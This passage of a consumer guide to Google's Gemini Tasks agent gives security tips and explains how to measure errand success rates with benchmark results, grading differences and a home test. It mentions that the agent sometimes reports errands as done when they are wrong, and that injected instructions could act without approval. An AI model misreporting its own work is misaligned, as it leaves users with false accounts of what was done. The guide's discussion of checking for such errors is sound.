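4. **Refuse saved passwords for important accounts.** When Gemini asks to sign in, allow it for a shop or a utility and decline for a bank, a health service or a second email account, where a mistake or an attack could do far more harm.
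5. **Leave approvals on for anything that leaves the account.** Don't choose "Always allow" for messages, web forms or purchases, because an injected instruction could then go through without a question. Check the recipient and the attachments each time.
6. **Add a card only when a task needs one, and set a spending cap.** A first errand can end with a full basket that the user pays for by hand.
7. **Find the delete buttons before they're needed.** Google's August help page puts them under "Settings and help", in the agent's own settings, with separate buttons for the remote browser and the remote computer. Using both after a sensitive task removes saved sign-ins and files that a later task could otherwise misuse. Turning the agent off deletes both as well.

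## How often errands succeed, and how to test it

Google doesn't seem to have published a completion rate for Tasks. The few published hands-on tests went well, but the reviewers picked the errands. On a benchmark of 812 web tasks, Gemini 4 Argon, the stronger model that subscribers get, succeeded about two thirds of the time. Neither result measures the free version, but users can learn a good deal by testing it on a few of their own errands.

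### What counts as success

An errand can end in four ways:

- **Done without help.** The result is right, and the user only had to approve a step such as sending an email.
- **Done after a hand-back.** The result is right, but the user had to sign in, solve a puzzle or type a card number along the way.
- **Reported done but wrong.** Gemini says it has finished, but the appointment is on the wrong day or the email went to the wrong Ana.
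- **Abandoned.** Gemini gives up, or the user loses patience and takes over for good.

Suppose someone gives Gemini 20 errands. It completes nine without help and five after a hand-back, gets three wrong but reports them as done, and abandons three. At least four different success rates can be calculated from those results.

| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many did Gemini get right without help? | 9 of 20 | 45% |
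| How many did it get right, with or without help? | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| How many did it report as done? | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Of those it reported as done, how many were right? | 14 of 17 | 82% |

An advertisement could truthfully cite 85 percent, and a critic could cite 45. The last row matters most for someone who rarely checks results, because about one in six "done" messages would be false. An abandoned errand is annoying but obvious, but the driver may not discover a wrong booking until they arrive at the garage.

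Real tests have the same problem. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) graded each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure. On the study's baseline website, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 26 of 50 runs, partly succeeded in 11 and failed 13. Its "strict" success rate was 52 percent, and its "functional" rate, which includes the partial successes, was 74 percent.

Many of the study's partial successes were broadly correct answers that left out information or ignored one of the conditions. That is good enough for some errands, such as a comparison of phone plans that misses one plan, but not for others, such as a restaurant booking for three when the party is four.

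The website also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 44 of 50 runs on a version of the site that the researchers designed for agents. An errand that fails at one shop may therefore succeed at another.

### What Google and reviewers have reported

Rijo reports that Google admits the agent still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Newsroom America's account of the announcement describes only errands that succeed and gives no failure rate. The only percentages for phone calls come from the old Duplex system.

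Two reviewers described four errands between them in August, when the agent was still called Spark. *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant* (Singh, 2026) covers one, and TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI* covers the other three.

| Errand | What Spark did | What it left to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to Amazon about a defective mattress | Found the order in Gmail and Amazon's support address, then drafted the email | Checking and sending the email |
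| Find a good deal on a 65-inch TV | Compared shops and put a TV in the cart | Approving the purchase |
| Plan a day out for two adults and two toddlers | Built a schedule, reserved a restaurant and prepared a museum ticket purchase | Approving the bookings |
| Apply for a child's library card | Filled in the form on the library's website | Approving the submission |

None of the four errands needed a person to step in. For the mattress complaint, Singh gave Spark only the product's name and estimated that doing it by hand would have taken at least 15 minutes. The library card is also a good errand for an agent, because reading a completed form is much quicker than filling one in.

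TechRadar asked for prices from Amazon, Best Buy, Costco and Walmart, including promo codes, but doesn't report whether the TV in the cart was the cheapest or whether the library accepted the application. All three TechRadar errands succeeded if the goal was to prepare everything for approval, but it is unknown whether the TV was delivered or the library card issued.

Singh had more mixed results with tasks other than the mattress. Spark's results contained "a few defects", and Singh had to check its work in another Google app and go back and forth with it. Singh found that Perplexity Computer, a rival agent, checked its own work better.

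Spark ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash during these tests, one generation behind the model in the free version. Singh's later errands with Uber and grocery apps, in November, used phone-screen control, so they don't test the browser in Tasks.

### How grading changes a benchmark score

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks, so a reviewer can't pick only the ones that work. The score still depends on which tasks the benchmark includes and who decides whether the agent finished them.

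*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The developers of the agent Browser Use had reported about 89 percent success on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, with people judging the results, the same agent succeeded about 30 percent of the time. OpenAI's Operator did best, at about 61 percent, but OpenAI had reported 87 percent on WebVoyager.

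Grading explains only part of the drop, because WebVoyager's tasks were also easier. WebVoyager used an AI model as the judge, and the model's verdicts often differed from people's. A lenient judge is most likely to miss a skipped condition. For example, if the task is to find a used car for under $20,000 with fewer than 50,000 miles, the judge might accept a page of cars that meet the price limit but not the mileage limit.

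### Where scores stand now

The latest results come from other benchmarks, so comparing them with the 2025 scores wouldn't measure progress. One of these is WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of an older test. It has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, which let agents change records without affecting a real business. An agent succeeds by returning the right answer or making the right change to the site. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists scores for Gemini 4 Argon and several rivals, including the developers' own NorthCUA-Pro.

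*WebArena-Pro* (2026) introduces another benchmark, which appears to have 300 tasks, judging by its percentages. Each agent has up to 50 steps and succeeds only if it earns full marks at the end. The test pairs each model with a harness, the software that runs the model's commands.

| Benchmark | Model and, where relevant, harness | Success |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Verified | NorthCUA-Pro | 73.9% |
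| WebArena-Verified | Kimi K3 | 71.6% |
| WebArena-Verified | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.8% |
| WebArena-Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.3% |
| WebArena-Pro | GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 62.3% |
| WebArena-Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 62.3% |
| WebArena-Pro | Kimi 3.1 Pro in OpenCode | 60.3% |
| WebArena-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode | 48.0% |
| WebArena-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro in GenericAgent | 30.3% |

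Argon leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 12 tasks out of 812, which could easily be chance. It trails NorthCUA-Pro by about 66 tasks, too many to dismiss as chance.

The last two rows are the most useful for judging Tasks. Moving Gemini 3.1 Pro from one harness to another raised its score by almost 18 points, more than the gap between it and the best models in the test, though the two harnesses also gave the model different kinds of input. Tasks uses Google's own harness, with connectors that let it skip the browser for many errands, so a model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well Tasks works. The free version also runs on Hydrogen, which may well do worse than Argon on hard tasks.

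Live websites are less predictable than self-hosted ones because they change their layouts, show pop-ups and sometimes block agents. *WebFovea* (2026) describes WebRetriever, a benchmark with 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites. In its end-to-end test, an agent must retrieve the information the task asks for. Google's computer-use agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 21 percent of the time, and people verified the results. That model is old now, so the figure is a poor guide to how Gemini 4 would do. WebRetriever's main finding was that success at navigating a site isn't enough to predict whether an agent completes the task, and this will probably hold for longer than the figure.

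Language seems to matter less for Gemini than for some rivals, which is good news for users in India. *LoWAgent* (2026) tested agents on six websites in five languages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, succeeded on 86.4 percent of tasks in English, 84.9 percent in Hindi and 82.7 percent in Bengali. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna fell from 83.6 percent in English to 74.7 percent in Hindi.

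### Finding the product and choosing well

An agent can find the right product and still get the order wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) reports separate scores for exploration, which seems to mean reaching the right part of a site, and for the final result. On shopping sites, Anthropic's computer-use agent scored 98.9 percent for exploration and 82.8 percent for the final result, while OpenAI's agent scored 95.6 and 78.9 percent.

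So most of the shopping failures came late, after the agent had found what it needed. A typical mistake would be the wrong size or quantity. On email tasks, however, Anthropic's agent scored 91.7 percent on both measures, so its failures there seem to have come earlier. For shoppers using Gemini, checking the basket would therefore probably catch more mistakes than watching it search.

An order can also go through for a product that was a poor choice. To study this, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) sent AI models to a mock online shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and labels. The random changes make it possible to isolate a cause. If the models buy a charger more often after it moves to the top row, and nothing else about it has changed, the position must be responsible.

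All the models favored products in the top row, but they favored different columns. A "sponsored" tag hurt a product's chances, while an endorsement from the shop helped. Lower prices and better ratings also helped, as they do with human shoppers, but how much they helped varied sharply between models. Sellers could also gain sales by slightly changing a product description to suit the AI buyer.

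These were 2025 models, and Gemini 4 may have different preferences. But if Gemini buys a $34.99 charger from the top row when an equally good one farther down costs $27.99, the user loses $7 on an errand that every completion score would count as a success. Avoiding sponsored products can also cost the user money, because the advertised charger may be the cheapest.

Models also make reasoning errors. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* found cases of models choosing the wrong product and overlooking conditions in the more complex tasks, even on the website built for agents.

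A user can check a choice by asking Gemini for a table of five products that meet the conditions, with the total price of each and the reason for rejecting four of them. The user can then sort the shop's page by price in a few seconds to see whether Gemini missed something cheaper. For an expensive purchase, repeating the request in a new thread is worthwhile. If Gemini picks a different product although prices and stock haven't changed, its first choice probably depended partly on page order or chance.

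### Why small errors add up

Suppose an errand has ten steps, Gemini gets each one right 98 percent of the time, and one error ruins the errand. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps go right is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

An agent that makes a mistake on one step in fifty would fail almost one in five ten-step errands. To succeed on 95 percent of them, it would have to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time.

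But agents can detect and fix some of their errors. If Gemini clicks the wrong date but detects the mistake on the next page, it can correct it and continue the errand. If it fixes half its errors, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time (98 percent on the first try, plus half of the remaining 2 percent), and the ten-step success rate rises to 90 percent.

| Share of errors the agent fixes | Each step ends well | Ten steps | Thirty steps |
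|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 82% | 55% |
| Half | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| Nine in ten | 99.8% | 98% | 94% |

Recovering from errors matters most on long errands. On a thirty-step errand, an agent that never fixes its errors succeeds a little more than half the time, while one that fixes nine in ten almost always succeeds.

In a web programming example from *WatchPoint* (2026), the model GLM-5 passed 25.0 percent of tasks at the first attempt and 44.5 percent when it could retry once. The tasks build on one another, so fixing an early failure probably also made it possible to pass later tasks. GLM-5 could see what had gone wrong from automatic tests, which Gemini often lacks. A restaurant's website will confirm a table for Saturday even if the user asked for Friday, so Gemini has to compare the confirmation with the original request to notice the mistake.

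Retrying also has risks. A second search does no harm, but a second order after an unclear error message can produce two chargers.

The 82 percent figure is only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent. If Gemini misunderstands the request at the start, the next nine steps can all succeed and still lead to the wrong result. A website that blocks Gemini today will probably block it tomorrow, so trying again is unlikely to help. But a monthly errand that has worked on the same site for half a year is probably more reliable than the calculation suggests.

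### How much ten errands can prove

Someone who tries ten errands and gets eight right might conclude that Gemini succeeds 80 percent of the time. Ten trials can't support such a precise answer. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives a range of plausible rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.8), n is the number of trials (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The numbers work out as follows:

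(0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384 ≈ 0.49 to 0.94

Eight successes in ten errands could come from an agent that fails half the time or one that rarely fails. Even ten out of ten leaves a range of plausible success rates from 72 to 100 percent. With 80 successes in 100 errands, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 percent, but few people want to run that many to evaluate a free app.

The formula also applies only if the trials are a fair sample of the errands the user cares about. Ten successful calendar entries are almost no evidence of how often grocery orders will succeed. The four August errands may not be a fair sample either, because reviewers tend to publish examples that make a good story.

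A small test is still worthwhile because it can quickly expose a large problem. If Gemini gets only two of ten errands right, the same formula gives a range of about 6 to 51 percent, and the user can reasonably stop there. The user can also look at the cause of each failure, such as a missing sign-in or a vague instruction.

### A test to run at home

A useful test takes about two weeks and ten ordinary errands.

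1. **Choose the errands before starting.** Write down ten that are due anyway, with a mix of email, calendar, web research and shopping. Choosing them in advance prevents the user from quietly dropping the difficult ones. Leave out anything that would be costly to get wrong.
2. **Define the right result.** For example, "all six school dates are in the calendar, at the right times". A definition written afterward tends to fit whatever Gemini did.
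3. **Estimate the time by hand.** Do this before Gemini starts, because an errand can seem harder after watching an agent struggle with it.
4. **Count minutes of attention.** Include writing the request, answering questions, signing in, reading approvals, checking the result and fixing mistakes. Don't count the time Gemini works alone while the user does something else.
5. **Check the result in the app itself.** Gemini's "done" message doesn't count as evidence.
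6. **Record where it failed.** The work panel usually shows whether Gemini got stuck at a sign-in page or misread the request from the start.

This score sheet has five invented errands filled in.

| Errand | Outcome | Hand-backs | User's minutes | Minutes by hand | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add six school dates to the calendar | Done without help | 0 | 3 | 10 | All six correct |
| Find last year's dentist invoice | Done without help | 0 | 1 | 4 | Right file |
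| Compare three phone plans | Done after a hand-back | 2 | 9 | 25 | Cheapest plan found |
| Fill a basket with ten groceries | Reported done but wrong | 1 | 14 | 12 | Salted butter, not unsalted |
| Book a haircut online | Abandoned | 1 | 8 | 5 | Site never loaded |
| **Total** | **3 of 5 right** | **4** | **35** | **56** | **21 minutes saved** |

Gemini got three of the five errands right, two of them without help. The user saved 21 minutes overall, 16 of them on the phone plans. The groceries and the haircut took longer with Gemini than by hand. These differences between errands are more informative than the 60 percent success rate, which has a Wilson interval of 23 to 88 percent.

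The user can record the quality of a choice in the notes column. For a purchase, this could be how much more Gemini's choice cost than the cheapest product that met every condition, since overpaying by $80 for a TV can outweigh saving ten minutes.

The weakest part of the sheet is the user's guess at how long a chore would take by hand. For frequent chores, such as sorting receipts, the user can instead toss a coin to decide whether to give the chore to Gemini or do it by hand, and time it either way. After about ten rounds, the user can compare measured times for the two methods.

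It's worth retrying each failed errand once with a better instruction and recording the result on a separate line. If "unsalted butter, and leave it out if they have none" fixes the grocery order, the original request was part of the problem, and the user can save the new wording as a skill. If the haircut site still won't load, booking by hand makes more sense.
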